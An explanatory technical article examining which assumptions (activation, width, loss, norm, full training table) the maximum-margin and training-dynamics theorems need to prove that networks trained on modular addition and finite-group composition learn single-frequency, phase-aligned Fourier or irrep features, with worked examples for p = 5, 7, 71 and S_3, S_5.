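# Which assumptions the group-arithmetic feature theorems need: activation, width, loss and regularization

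## The task, the network and the predictions being tested

Addition modulo p adds two whole numbers between 0 and p−1 and subtracts p if the sum is p or more, like adding hours on a clock face with p hours. Since about 2022, researchers have used this task to study what a trained neural network computes internally, and why it learns that computation when others would also work. The weights of small networks trained on modular addition usually end up forming sinusoids. Edelman, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Where Do Features Come From?*, credit this finding to Neel Nanda and colleagues, who found sines and cosines of angles in small transformers. Several theorems now show that certain networks must end up with such weights. Each theorem assumes a particular activation, width, loss and penalty or starting point, and networks in practical use violate most of these assumptions. To find out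 which assumptions matter, we need to state the task, the network and the claims exactly.

### The table and the network

Let p be an odd prime. The whole task then fits in a table with p rows and p columns. For p = 5 it reads:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

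Most of the theorems assume training on the full table of p² entries. Experimenters often train on only part of the table and test on the rest. This sometimes produces grokking, in which accuracy on the held-out entries rises long after the network has fitted the training entries.

The network receives a and b as one-hot vectors, lists of p numbers with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. This coding contains no hint that 3 lies next to 4, so any circular pattern in the trained weights must come from the table. It also makes the algebra simple. Multiplying a weight vector u by the one-hot vector for a picks out a single entry, u(a), so a weight vector is the same thing as a function on the numbers 0 to p−1. The network with one hidden layer is

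f(a,b) = Σ_i w_i σ(u_i(a) + v_i(b)).

Neuron i adds two numbers, one from each operand, applies the activation function σ, and multiplies the result by an output vector w_i with one entry w_i(c) for each possible answer c. Summing these vectors over all the neurons gives the p logits, and the network's answer is the c with the largest logit. The number of neurons is the width. Proofs mostly use the quadratic activation σ(x) = x², while practitioners more often use ReLU, σ(x) = max{x, 0}. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) uses separate input weights u_i and v_i for the two operands (untied inputs). *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weights for both, so u_i = v_i (tied inputs).

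Training lowers a loss, such as cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. The softmax function computes these probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Cross-entropy approaches zero only as the gap between the correct logit and every other logit grows without limit. Squared loss is the sum of the squared differences between the logits and the one-hot vector of the correct answer, and it can reach zero at finite weights. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fixed fraction at each training step. Under plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss.

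### Sinusoids on p points

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a weight vector as a mixture of oscillations. Its coefficients are

û(j) = Σ_x u(x) e^(−2πijx/p), for j = 0, 1, …, p−1,

and û(j) measures how much of u goes round the circle j times as x runs from 0 to p−1. Weights are real numbers, and this forces û(p−j) to be the complex conjugate of û(j): the same size with the opposite phase. The two coefficients therefore describe one real wave, r cos(2πjx/p + θ), with a size r and a phase θ. So the p coefficients reduce to a constant part and (p−1)/2 nonzero frequencies, each made of a cosine and a sine.

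For p = 5 there are two frequencies. Their cosines take these values:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(2πx/5) | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| cos(4πx/5) | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 0.309 | −0.809 |

The weight vector (0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309, 1) is the upper row shifted by one place, so it contains only frequency 1, with a phase of 2π/5. The vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) contains every frequency, and all five of its coefficients equal 1. It equals 1/5 plus 2/5 of each row, which gives 1/5 + 2/5 + 2/5 = 1 at x = 0 and 0.2 + 0.124 − 0.324 = 0 at x = 1.

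One way to add modulo p with sinusoids is to choose a frequency k and give each candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p). The score equals 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns, which means that p divides k(a+b−c). Since p is prime and does not divide k, it must divide a+b−c, so the score peaks only at c = a+b modulo p. For example, if p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4, the correct answer is 2. For c = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, frequency 1 gives the scores −0.809, 0.309, 1, 0.309, −0.809 and frequency 2 gives 0.309, −0.809, 1, −0.809, 0.309. Adding the two scores for each c gives −0.5, −0.5, 2, −0.5, −0.5.

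In general, the sum over all frequencies is (p−1)/2 at the correct answer and −1/2 at every other. (A proof by Morwani and colleagues gives 0 for the wrong answers, but this error doesn't affect the argument, which needs only that they all score the same.) A single frequency also ranks the correct answer first, but at p = 71 it separates that answer from the highest-scoring wrong one by only 1 − cos(2π/71), about 0.004. All 35 frequencies together separate them by 35.5, or roughly 1 per frequency. However, earlier work summarized in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes networks that grok as relying on only a few frequencies.

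A quadratic neuron produces the required cosine almost directly. Expanding its square gives u(a)²w(c) + v(b)²w(c) + 2u(a)v(b)w(c), and only the last term depends on both inputs. If u, v and w are cosines of frequency k with phases θ_u, θ_v and θ_w, that term splits into four cosines, one of which is cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p + θ_u + θ_v − θ_w). This cosine peaks at c = a + b (mod p) when θ_w = θ_u + θ_v. The other terms are noise, most of which cancels when many neurons share a frequency and have different phases. Some noise always remains when the inputs are tied, and He and colleagues calculate that even a perfectly balanced quadratic network has false peaks at 2a and 2b, half as high as the true one.

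### Other groups

A finite group is a finite set with an associative operation, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. Addition modulo p is one example. The smallest group in which order matters is S_3, the six ways of rearranging three objects: the identity, three swaps and two cyclic shifts. Swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives a different arrangement from doing the swaps in the reverse order. The learning task is again a table, now six by six, whose entry for inputs a and b is ab. Because order matters, the network has to distinguish the left operand from the right one, so *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses untied inputs.

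A representation assigns a matrix R(g) to each group element so that R(gh) = R(g)R(h). An irreducible representation, or irrep, is one that no change of coordinates splits into smaller blocks. S_3 has three irreps. The trivial irrep assigns 1 to every element, and the sign irrep assigns −1 to the swaps and 1 to the rest. The third treats the three objects as the corners of an equilateral triangle, so that cyclic shifts become rotations, swaps become reflections, and each element has a 2×2 matrix. The entries of these matrices give 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 orthogonal functions on the group, so every weight vector of length six is a unique linear combination of them. Decomposing a vector this way is the Fourier transform for S_3, with irreps in place of frequencies.

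The character χ(g), the trace of R(g), is the counterpart of the cosine. For the two-dimensional irrep of S_3, it is 2 at the identity, −1 at the cyclic shifts and 0 at the swaps, so χ(abc⁻¹) is largest exactly when c = ab. The sign character alone does not single out c = ab, because it is 1 at the two cyclic shifts as well as at the identity. Adding the sign character to twice the two-dimensional one gives 5 at the identity and −1 at the other five elements. The sum of cosines is likewise equal at all elements other than the identity.

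### Five predictions and their measures

All five predictions concern the weights of a trained network, and a network can answer every entry correctly while violating most of them.

One prediction is that each neuron has a single nonzero frequency k, with u, v and w all cosines of that frequency, up to size and phase. In a general group, all three vectors lie in the span of one nontrivial irrep's matrix entries. Morwani et al. measure purity, the largest share of a vector's Fourier energy that one frequency holds. This measure must count the coefficients at j and p−j together, because otherwise a perfect cosine would score only one half. The vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) scores 2/5. He et al. use the inverse participation ratio, the sum of the fourth powers of the coefficients divided by the square of the sum of their squares. Applied to one magnitude per frequency, it equals 1 for a single frequency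 and 1/n for n equally strong ones. Either measure can be perfect for u, v and w separately while their frequencies differ, so a full check also compares the frequencies.

Phase alignment means that the output phase equals the sum of the two input phases, θ_w = θ_u + θ_v up to whole turns. With tied inputs, the output phase is twice the input phase. The usual evidence is a scatter plot of one side of the equation against the other. To follow alignment through training, He and colleagues also average |sin(2φ − ψ)| over the neurons, where φ is the input phase and ψ the output phase. This quantity is zero for aligned neurons but also for neurons whose output phase is off by exactly half a turn, so the plot is the safer check. For irreps of dimension two or more, a matrix of coefficients replaces the phase. In the paper on general groups, He and colleagues define alignment to mean that the output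 matrix is a positive multiple of the product of the two input matrices.

Frequency coverage means that at least one neuron uses each nonzero frequency, or each nontrivial irrep. It fails if a histogram of the neurons' dominant frequencies has an empty bin. Equal bins are a stronger property than coverage. *Grokking Can Be Steered* instead sums the power at each frequency over all neurons in a layer. Similar totals across frequencies could come from pure neurons with different frequencies or from neurons that each mix every frequency, so purity must also be measured to distinguish the two cases.

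Among the neurons of one frequency, the phases are close to uniform on the circle. He and colleagues test this with the averages of cos(nφ) and sin(nφ) for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which should all be near zero. The higher multiples are necessary because two neurons with phases 0 and π pass at n = 1 but fail at n = 2. For noise to cancel in their tied quadratic network, only the sums of e^(2iφ) and e^(4iφ) need to vanish within each frequency, which is a weaker condition than uniformity. Four neurons with phases 0, π/4, π/2 and 3π/4 satisfy it. (The printed definition places the sum inside the exponent, evidently a misprint.)

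The margin on one table entry is the correct logit minus the largest wrong logit, and the network's margin is the smallest of these over the table. Scaling up all the weights increases the margin without changing any answer. In a quadratic network, multiplying all weights by 10 multiplies the logits by 1,000, because a neuron's output grows as the third power of its weights (its homogeneity degree is 3; a ReLU neuron without bias has degree 2). The normalized margin removes this effect by scaling the weights to norm 1. It uses the L_{2,b} norm, which is computed by raising the ordinary length of each neuron's combined weights to the power b, summing over neurons and taking the b-th root. With b = 2, this is the ordinary length of all the weights together. The normalized margin depends on b, so a reported value is hard to interpret unless the norm is given. The prediction is that training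 brings the normalized margin to the largest value any network of that form can have, and the test is to plot the normalized margin during training and compare it with that maximum.

### Optimum theorems and dynamics theorems

A correct network need not have any of the sinusoidal structure. Morwani and colleagues construct a quadratic network that memorizes the table without error, using two neurons per entry, or 2p² in all. Its weight vectors are one-hot up to sign and scale, with their energy spread evenly over the whole Fourier spectrum. Andrey Gromov wrote down explicit weights for a sinusoidal network in 2023, but, as *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) points out, he did not analyze training. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes more generally that training does not necessarily discover Fourier features just because they can represent the task.

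Two kinds of theorem address this gap. An optimum theorem describes every network that is best by a chosen criterion. In their maximum-margin theorem, Morwani et al. prove that any sufficiently wide quadratic network with the largest normalized margin has single-frequency, phase-aligned neurons that together cover every frequency. The theorem does not show that gradient descent reaches such a network. A dynamics theorem describes how the weights change during training from a specified start. He et al. prove that training from random weights drives each neuron to a single irrep with probability one. Their proof replaces cross-entropy with an approximation suited to the small-logit regime, the early part of training from small weights, when the softmax output is still almost uniform. A dynamics theorem can hold even if the final network is not optimal by any criterion.

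Both kinds have the form "if these assumptions hold, the weights look like this", and the converse does not follow. If an assumption is removed, a step of the proof may fail while the conclusion remains true for another reason. For example, the expansion of the square used above has no equivalent for ReLU, so an argument that relies on it does not apply to ReLU networks. Yet when Edelman and colleagues trained a ReLU network on addition modulo 71, almost all of each neuron's input spectrum was concentrated at one frequency. The weights were not quite smooth sinusoids, and they suspect that the ReLU causes the difference.

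Such a run supports the prediction but does not widen the theorem's scope. The maximum-margin theorem covers every odd prime and every optimal network, whereas a run covers one prime, one width, one optimizer and a finite number of steps. The sinusoids in the run might also come from the early training dynamics rather than from margin maximization. A quadratic network with impure neurons does not refute the theorem if its normalized margin is still below the maximum, because the theorem applies only to networks that reach the maximum.

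## The maximum-margin theorem and where each assumption enters

The maximum-margin theorem, Theorem 7 of Morwani and colleagues, describes the optimal networks for addition modulo p and gives the exact value of the largest normalized margin. The proof is a chain of fairly simple steps, and each assumption enters at an identifiable step.

### Statement and a small case

Let p be an odd prime, and consider networks of the form

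f(a,b) = Σ_i (u_i(a) + v_i(b))² w_i

with no biases, untied inputs and at least 4(p−1) neurons. Write ω_i for the list of all 3p weights of neuron i. The theorem measures the weights by their L_{2,3} norm, (Σ_i ‖ω_i‖³)^(1/3), and takes the margin over the full table. The largest normalized margin is then

γ* = √(2/27) / (√p (p−1)).

In any network that attains γ*, every neuron with nonzero weights consists of three cosines with the same amplitude λ and the same frequency k:

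u(a) = λ cos(2πka/p + θ_u), v(b) = λ cos(2πkb/p + θ_v), w(c) = λ cos(2πkc/p + θ_w),

where θ_u + θ_v = θ_w. Moreover, each of the frequencies 1, …, (p−1)/2 belongs to at least one neuron. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates the theorem with the same width and the same full table.

For p = 7 there are three frequencies, the required width is 24, and γ* = √(2/27) / (6√7) ≈ 0.0171. For p = 71 the required width is 280 and γ* ≈ 0.00046. Adding neurons can never lower the maximum margin, because the extra ones can have zero weights. By the theorem, the maximum margin stops rising at width 4(p−1) or earlier. The section on width discusses whether the conclusions need that many neurons.

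### From cross-entropy to the margin

Training lowers a loss, and nothing in the definition of cross-entropy mentions a margin. The connection comes from a limit theorem. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, study the penalized loss

L_λ(θ) = cross-entropy + λ‖θ‖^r,

where r is any fixed positive power and the norm can be any norm. They assume that the logits are continuous and homogeneous in the weights and that some network of the given form has a positive margin. Under these conditions, the normalized margin of a global minimizer of L_λ approaches γ* as λ goes to zero. A global minimizer is a set of weights with the lowest penalized loss of all.

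Suppose the minimizer has norm R and normalized margin γ. The quadratic network has homogeneity degree 3, so the smallest gap between a correct logit and the largest incorrect one is R³γ, and the cross-entropy is roughly e^(−R³γ). A maximum-margin network, with normalized margin γ*, has the same penalty when scaled to norm R, so the minimizer's cross-entropy must be at least as low. For large R, this is impossible if γ is clearly below γ*, because the difference between the exponentials would outweigh any constant factor. With n training pairs, γ can fall short of γ* by at most about log(n(p−1))/R³. This bound goes to zero as λ shrinks, because cross-entropy cannot approach zero while the weights stay bounded, and so R grows without limit.

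For the full table at p = 71, log(n(p−1)) is about 12.8. The guarantee therefore means little until R³γ*, the margin before normalization, is well above 12.8.

This step uses the homogeneity of the network. A bias added to the logits would break homogeneity, because the bias has degree 1 and the rest of the network has degree 3. A trainable bias inside the square would preserve it, since the output would still have degree 3 in all the parameters together. The limit argument also uses the exponential tail of cross-entropy and a vanishing penalty. It does not yet need the L_{2,3} norm, the quadratic activation or modular addition.

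The limit theorem does not show that training reaches a global minimizer. The loss is not convex in the weights, so gradient descent could converge elsewhere. Wei and colleagues prove that training comes close to the global minimum for an infinitely wide two-layer network with homogeneity degree 2. Their algorithm adds noise that, informally, amounts to re-initializing a tiny fraction of the neurons at every step. This result does not apply to the network in Theorem 7, which has finite width and degree 3.

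They also bound the margin of approximate minimizers, but only loosely. If the penalty is the cube of the norm and λ is small enough, a network whose loss is at most twice the minimum has a margin of at least γ*/20. Theorem 7 applies only to networks that attain γ* exactly, so this bound doesn't show that approximate minimizers use sinusoids.

Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li study training in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019). As Morwani and colleagues summarize this line of work, once the loss is low enough, the weights of a homogeneous network tend in direction to a KKT point of the margin problem, even without regularization. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum but may not be the global maximum. Lyu and Li also normalize by the Euclidean norm of all the weights, whereas Theorem 7 uses the L_{2,3} norm.

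The limit theorem concerns only the global minimizer, as Edelman and colleagues say in a footnote. They overstate it when they write that it implies that standard training with a small enough penalty tends towards the maximum-margin solution. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), which studies modular arithmetic with more inputs, is more careful. It treats the maximum-margin solution as a surrogate to avoid analyzing non-convex training.

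### One certificate for all optimal networks

The rest of the proof is about the margin alone, which is awkward to maximize because it is a minimum over all p² table entries. Morwani and colleagues replace the minimum by an average, using a network θ* and a probability distribution q* over the table entries. The two form a certificate pair if

- q* puts weight only on entries where the margin of θ* is smallest, and
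- no network of norm at most 1 has a larger average margin under q* than θ* has.

Suppose such a pair exists, and let θ be any other network of norm at most 1. The smallest margin of θ is at most its average margin under q*. This average is at most the average for θ*, which equals the smallest margin of θ*. So θ* has the largest margin possible.

The same chain of inequalities applies to any other network θ that attains γ*. Each inequality must then be an equality, so θ also maximizes the average margin. It's therefore enough to find every network that maximizes this average, which is much easier than solving the original problem.

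For modular addition they take q* to be uniform over all p² entries, so the first condition requires θ* to have the same margin on every entry. This is one place where the proof needs the full table, because the Fourier calculation below depends on a and b varying independently over all p values, as they do under the uniform distribution.

### Averaging over the wrong answers

The problem does not yet split into single neurons, because the margin subtracts the largest wrong logit. Each logit is a sum over neurons, but the largest entry of a sum of vectors is generally not the sum of their largest entries. The class-weighted margin instead subtracts a weighted average of the wrong logits, which does split into a sum over neurons. For modular addition, all p−1 wrong answers get the same weight, 1/(p−1).

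In the earlier example of 3 + 4 modulo 5, frequency 1 has a margin of 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. Its scores for the wrong answers average −0.25, so its class-weighted margin is 1.25. Frequency 2 has the same margin and class-weighted margin. When the network adds both frequencies, the correct answer scores 2 and each wrong answer scores −0.5, so the margin is 2.5. The two class-weighted margins also add up to 2.5, while the two ordinary margins add up to only 1.382.

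A weighted average of the wrong answers' scores never exceeds their maximum, so the class-weighted margin is at least as large as the ordinary one. The two margins are equal when all the wrong answers tie, as in the sum of the two frequencies. If θ* maximizes the average class-weighted margin and its wrong answers tie, it also maximizes the average ordinary margin, and the certificate works. Morwani and colleagues label the tie condition C.1. It constrains only θ*, which they construct by hand, so it does not restrict the networks the theorem covers.

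### A single neuron in Fourier space

The average class-weighted margin of one neuron whose weights have length at most 1 depends only on the product term in its output. That output, (u(a) + v(b))²w(c), expands into u(a)²w(c), v(b)²w(c) and the product term 2u(a)v(b)w(c). Adding a constant to w raises all the logits equally and doesn't change the margin, so we can assume w has mean zero. For a fixed a, the sum a + b takes each possible answer exactly once as b runs from 0 to p−1, so the average of u(a)²w(a+b) over b is u(a)² times the mean of w, which is zero. The squared terms also average to zero for v(b)²w(c) and for the wrong answers.

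Substituting the Fourier expansions into that term leaves sums of complex exponentials over a and over b. They cancel unless the coefficients of u and v have the same index j and the coefficient of w has index −j. Subtracting the average over the wrong answers removes j = 0 and multiplies the rest by p/(p−1). The result is

2/((p−1)p²) · Σ_{j≠0} û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j).

Because the weights are real, the terms for j and −j are complex conjugates. Adding them gives a sum over the (p−1)/2 real frequencies,

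4/((p−1)p²) · Σ_k |û(k)| |v̂(k)| |ŵ(k)| cos(θ_u(k) + θ_v(k) − θ_w(k)).

This calculation needs the quadratic activation, because squaring produces a single product of one function of a and one function of b. It also needs the full table. If some pairs were missing, a + b would not take each answer equally often, and the cancellations would fail in general.

The length of the weights does not depend on their phases, so the best neuron makes every cosine in the formula equal to 1, which requires phase alignment, θ_u + θ_v = θ_w. If θ_u + θ_v differs from θ_w by an angle δ, the neuron contributes cos δ times as much as an aligned one.

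The sizes |û(k)|, |v̂(k)| and |ŵ(k)| are limited by the norm. Here the paper contains a slip. The outline of the proof in the main text prints the limit as

Σ_{j≠0} (|û(j)|² + |v̂(j)|² + |ŵ(j)|²) ≤ 1.

For the transform that the paper defines, which has no factor of 1/√p, the sum of |û(j)|² over all j is p times the sum of u(x)². A neuron of length 1 therefore has a total Fourier energy of p, and the bound should be p, as it is in the appendix. The value of γ* confirms this. If all the energy sits at one frequency, there are six nonzero coefficients, two for each of u, v and w. With a bound of p, each has size √(p/6), and the formula gives

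4/((p−1)p²) · (p/6)^(3/2) = √(2/27) / (√p (p−1)) = γ*.

With a bound of 1, the result would be too small by a factor of p^(3/2). For p = 7, it would be 0.00093 instead of the correct 0.0171. The theorem is unaffected.

A neuron does better with one frequency than with a mixture. Let z(k) be the sum of the three squared sizes at frequency k. For a given z(k), the product |û(k)||v̂(k)||ŵ(k)| is at most (z(k)/3)^(3/2), with equality only when the three sizes agree, which is why u, v and w end up with equal amplitudes. The remaining problem is to divide a fixed total of z among the frequencies to maximize the sum of z(k)^(3/2). Because 3/2 is greater than 1, the sum is largest when the whole total is at one frequency. Two equal halves give 2 × (1/2)^(3/2), or about 0.71 of the single-frequency value, and a division into 90% and 10% gives about 0.89. For p = 7, an equal division among all three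 frequencies gives about 0.58.

The exponent 3/2 arises because the output is cubic in the weights while a neuron's squared length is a sum of squares. So the selection of a single frequency depends on the activation and on using Euclidean length within each neuron. The argument so far does not use the exponent with which the norm combines different neurons.

### Combining the neurons

Scaling a unit-norm neuron to length ‖ω_i‖ multiplies its output by ‖ω_i‖³. The average class-weighted margin of a whole network is therefore at most γ* times Σ_i ‖ω_i‖³. If the L_{2,3} norm is 1, this sum is 1, so the bound is γ*. The network reaches the bound whenever all its nonzero neurons are optimal, however it divides the norm among them.

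This is the step that needs the L_{2,3} norm. Its exponent matches the homogeneity degree, so a single neuron and a hundred neurons can do equally well on average. Morwani and colleagues use this freedom to choose a mixture of neurons that has equal margins on all entries and ties among all the wrong answers. (A later section deals with other exponents, which take the freedom away.)

Their construction starts from the identity

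cos(A + B − C) = cos A cos B cos C − sin A sin B cos C + sin A cos B sin C + cos A sin B sin C.

Two neurons suffice for each of the four products. One has weights u, v and w, and the other has u, −v and −w. Together they give

(u(a) + v(b))² w(c) − (u(a) − v(b))² w(c) = 4u(a)v(b)w(c),

so the unwanted squares cancel exactly. Each frequency takes eight neurons, and (p−1)/2 frequencies take 4(p−1). That is the only source of the width in the theorem.

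For p = 7, the network has 24 neurons of equal norm. Every weight vector is a cosine with amplitude 0.107, which makes the network's L_{2,3} norm 1. Each frequency k contributes 4 × 0.107³ ≈ 0.0049 times cos(2πk(a+b−c)/7) to the logit for c. The three cosines sum to 3 at the correct answer and to −1/2 at every other answer, so the logits are about 0.0147 and −0.0024. Their difference is 0.0171 for all 49 input pairs (a, b), which matches γ*.

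This argument needs untied inputs because the second neuron of each pair flips the sign of v without flipping u, which is impossible when the inputs are tied. An optimal tied neuron of frequency k has output phase 2θ_u, and its term u(a)²w(c) contains a positive multiple of cos(2πk(c−2a)/p) for every θ_u. These contributions add across neurons of that frequency instead of cancelling, so the false peak at c = 2a remains. The wrong answers then cannot tie, so this certificate cannot be used.

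### Every frequency must appear

So far the argument shows that an optimal network contains only single-frequency, aligned neurons. It could still leave some frequencies out. To exclude this, return to the chain of inequalities. In any network that attains γ*, every entry has margin γ*, and all the wrong answers to a given entry tie. The logits must therefore have the form

F(a,b) + γ* · [c = a + b],

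where F does not depend on c, and the bracket is 1 for the correct answer and 0 otherwise.

We take the Fourier transform of both sides in a, b and c together. The bracket has a nonzero coefficient at (j, j, −j) for every j. F is constant in c, so its coefficient there is zero unless j = 0. In a neuron of frequency k, the terms u(a)²w(c) and v(b)²w(c) have nonzero coefficients only where the index of b or of a, respectively, is zero. The product term has nonzero coefficients only where all three indices are k or −k. So for each k ≠ 0, the coefficient at (k, k, −k) can come only from neurons of frequency k, and there must be at least one.

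Coverage therefore depends on the full table a second time, because the logits must have this form for every pair. It also requires every wrong answer to have a positive weight, since otherwise some wrong answers could fall below the tie.

The same coefficients also imply a result that Theorem 7 does not list. Each aligned neuron contributes a positive amount at (k, k, −k), in proportion to ‖ω_i‖³, and the total must be the same for every k. The sum of ‖ω_i‖³ over the neurons of one frequency therefore equals 2/(p−1), which is a third of the total when p = 7. The number of neurons may still differ between frequencies, because one neuron with a large norm can contribute as much as several with smaller norms.

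Other coefficients must be zero, such as the one at (k, k, −k) with the sign of any one index reversed. This forces the sum of ‖ω_i‖³ e^(2iθ) over the neurons of each frequency to be zero, for θ equal to θ_u, θ_v or θ_w. The phases of an optimal network are therefore balanced in this limited sense, but they need not be evenly spread. In the 24-neuron network above, every phase is a multiple of a quarter turn, so the average of cos(4θ) is 1, whereas evenly spread phases would give a value near 0. The maximum-margin argument therefore does not support the prediction of evenly spread phases, at least for untied quadratic networks.

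### Groups with real irreps

Theorem 9 of the same paper covers finite groups whose irreps can all be written with real matrices. It doesn't include Theorem 7 as a special case, since the nontrivial irreps of addition modulo an odd prime are complex. The network, the full table and the L_{2,3} norm are as before. Write d for the dimension of an irrep R and |G| for the number of group elements, and let all sums run over the nontrivial irreps. The theorem requires a width of at least 2Σd³, and it gives the maximum margin as

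γ* = 2 / (3√(3|G|) · Σ d^(5/2)).

In every network that attains this margin, each neuron uses a single nontrivial irrep, and every nontrivial irrep belongs to at least one neuron.

There is one further assumption, which concerns conjugacy classes. Two elements g and g′ are conjugate if g′ = hgh⁻¹ for some h in the group, and a character has the same value on all the elements of a class. For every class C other than that of the identity, the theorem requires

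Σ d^(3/2) χ(C) < 0.

The condition comes from the weights on the wrong answers. If these were all equal, as in modular addition, the best value for a neuron of irrep R would be proportional to 1/√d. On S_3, the best value for the one-dimensional sign irrep would then be √2 times that for the two-dimensional irrep. But the sign irrep takes the same value on different elements, so a network made only of its neurons has no positive margin, and the certificate fails. Morwani and colleagues therefore let the weight of a wrong answer c depend on the conjugacy class of abc⁻¹. They choose the weights so that the best neurons of all the nontrivial irreps achieve the same value, which makes each weight equal to −Σ d^(3/2) χ(C) divided by Σ d^(5/2). The character condition is exactly the requirement that these weights be positive.

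S_3 has two nontrivial irreps, of dimensions 1 and 2, so the required width is 2(1 + 8) = 18, and γ* is about 0.0236. The characters are −1 and 0 for the swaps, and the sum is −1. They are 1 and −1 for the cyclic shifts, and the sum is 1 − 2^(3/2), or about −1.83. Both classes therefore meet the condition. The weights are 0.150 for each of the three swaps and 0.275 for each of the two cyclic shifts, which add up to 1.

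S_5, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects, has nontrivial irreps of dimensions 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The sum of the cubes is 595, so the width is 1,190, and γ* is about 0.00013. The character table in the paper gives these sums:

| Conjugacy class of S_5 | Elements | Σ d^(3/2) χ(C) |
|---|---|---|
| one swap | 10 | −1.00 |
| two separate swaps | 15 | −6.03 |
| cycle of three | 20 | −5.36 |
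| cycle of four | 30 | −1.00 |
| cycle of five | 24 | −0.30 |
| a swap and a cycle of three | 20 | −1.00 |

All six values are negative, but the one for 5-cycles is only slightly below zero. According to Morwani and colleagues, the condition holds for the symmetric groups up to S_5.

The proof of Theorem 9 establishes alignment, although the theorem's statement does not mention it. Each weight vector has a matrix of coefficients for the irrep it uses. The bound on a neuron's contribution holds with equality only if the output matrix is a positive multiple of the product of the two input matrices. This is how He and colleagues define alignment for general groups. Equality also requires all three matrices to have rank one, a restriction with no counterpart for the single phases of modular addition.

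When the character condition fails, an appendix to the paper offers a partial replacement. The method selects some of the irreps and an equal number of conjugacy classes, then solves two systems of linear equations. The first determines the weights of the wrong answers, so that neurons of all the selected irreps do equally well. The second determines how strongly the network uses each selected irrep, so that wrong answers in the selected classes tie. The solutions must be nonnegative, no omitted irrep may do better than the selected ones, and no wrong answer in an omitted class may score higher than the tied ones.

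If a selection passes these checks, it yields a maximum-margin network in which every neuron still uses a single irrep. Full coverage is lost, because the network needs only the selected irreps. The appendix does not prove that a suitable selection exists for every group, although the main text describes this outcome as the general case. Coverage therefore seems the more fragile of the two conclusions, even when all the assumptions about the network hold.

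### The memorizing network has a smaller margin

The proof also shows why the network of 2p² neurons that memorizes the table falls short of the maximum margin. The two neurons for each entry differ in the signs of their second input weights and their output weights, so their outputs cancel on every other entry and add up to 1 at the chosen answer. This construction doesn't use the structure of addition, so it works for any table, including one filled in at random.

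Morwani and colleagues remark that such solutions have a lower margin. If the weights within each neuron are in their best proportions, the normalized margin of the memorizing network is 2/(3√3 p²). For p = 7 this is 0.0079, or 46% of γ*. For p = 71 it is 17% of γ*, and for large p the ratio is close to √(2/p). The memorizing network's margin therefore becomes a smaller fraction of γ* as p grows, but at p = 71 it is still well above the γ*/20 that the limit theorem guarantees for a network with twice the minimal loss. By that bound, a loss within a factor of two of the minimum does not rule out memorization.

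They add that training does not reach such solutions because their margin is lower. Theorem 7 does not concern training, so this claim has to rest on experiments.

### Quadratic networks trained on the full table

For p = 71, Morwani and colleagues trained a quadratic network of width 500 on all 5,041 entries with an L_{2,3} penalty of 10⁻⁴. They ran gradient descent for 40,000 steps and doubled the learning rate ten times, from 0.05 to 51.2, because the gradient of the loss shrinks exponentially during training. The purity of the input weights was scattered at the start but almost exactly 1 for all the neurons by the end, while in a ReLU network in the same paper it stopped near 0.9. The neurons were spread almost equally over the 35 frequencies, and the normalized margin rose towards γ*. Edelman and colleagues report that the margin also approached its maximum for p = 23.

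The run on S_5 used 2,000 neurons, stochastic gradient descent with batches of 1,000 entries and a penalty of 10⁻⁵. After 75,000 steps the margin was again approaching the predicted value, and each neuron's weights were concentrated in one irrep. Higher-dimensional irreps had more neurons, as in the proof's construction, which uses 2d³ neurons for an irrep of dimension d (2 for the sign irrep and 432 for the six-dimensional one). Smaller runs on S_3 with 30 neurons and on S_4 with 200 gave similar results.

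All these networks satisfy the theorems' assumptions about activation, inputs, table, norm and width. The runs test whether gradient descent from a random start gets close to the global maximum, which the limit theorem leaves open. In these cases it did. The paper doesn't plot the phases, but the margins are indirect evidence of alignment, because badly aligned neurons would keep the margin below γ*.

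The runs are weaker evidence that training favors sinusoids over memorization. The memorizing network needs 10,082 neurons for p = 71, about twenty times as many as the trained network had, and 28,800 for S_5, where the trained network had 2,000. None of the trained networks could hold that particular solution, so the runs cannot show whether gradient descent would learn it in a network wide enough to hold it.

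## Quadratic, polynomial and sine activations

The maximum-margin proof relies on the product 2u(a)v(b) in the expansion of (u(a) + v(b))². Any network that adds correctly needs some mixing of the operands of this kind, but activations differ in how they produce it and what weights they need.

### Why a linear activation fails

With a linear activation, a neuron outputs u(a)w(c) + v(b)w(c). Summing over the neurons gives logits of the form A(a,c) + B(b,c), and no choice of A and B gets the whole table right. Suppose we set c to the correct answer a + b and average A(a,c) over the table. As in the margin proof, a + b takes every value once for each a, so the result is the average of A over all a and c. The same is true of B, so the correct answers have the same average logit as all answers together. But in a network without errors, the correct answer would score above average on every entry,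 so the correct answers would have a higher average logit.

The quadratic activation mixes a and b through the term 2u(a)v(b)w(c). When u, v and w are cosines of the same frequency, this term contains a wave that peaks at c = a + b, because 2 cos α cos β = cos(α + β) + cos(α − β).

### More than two summands

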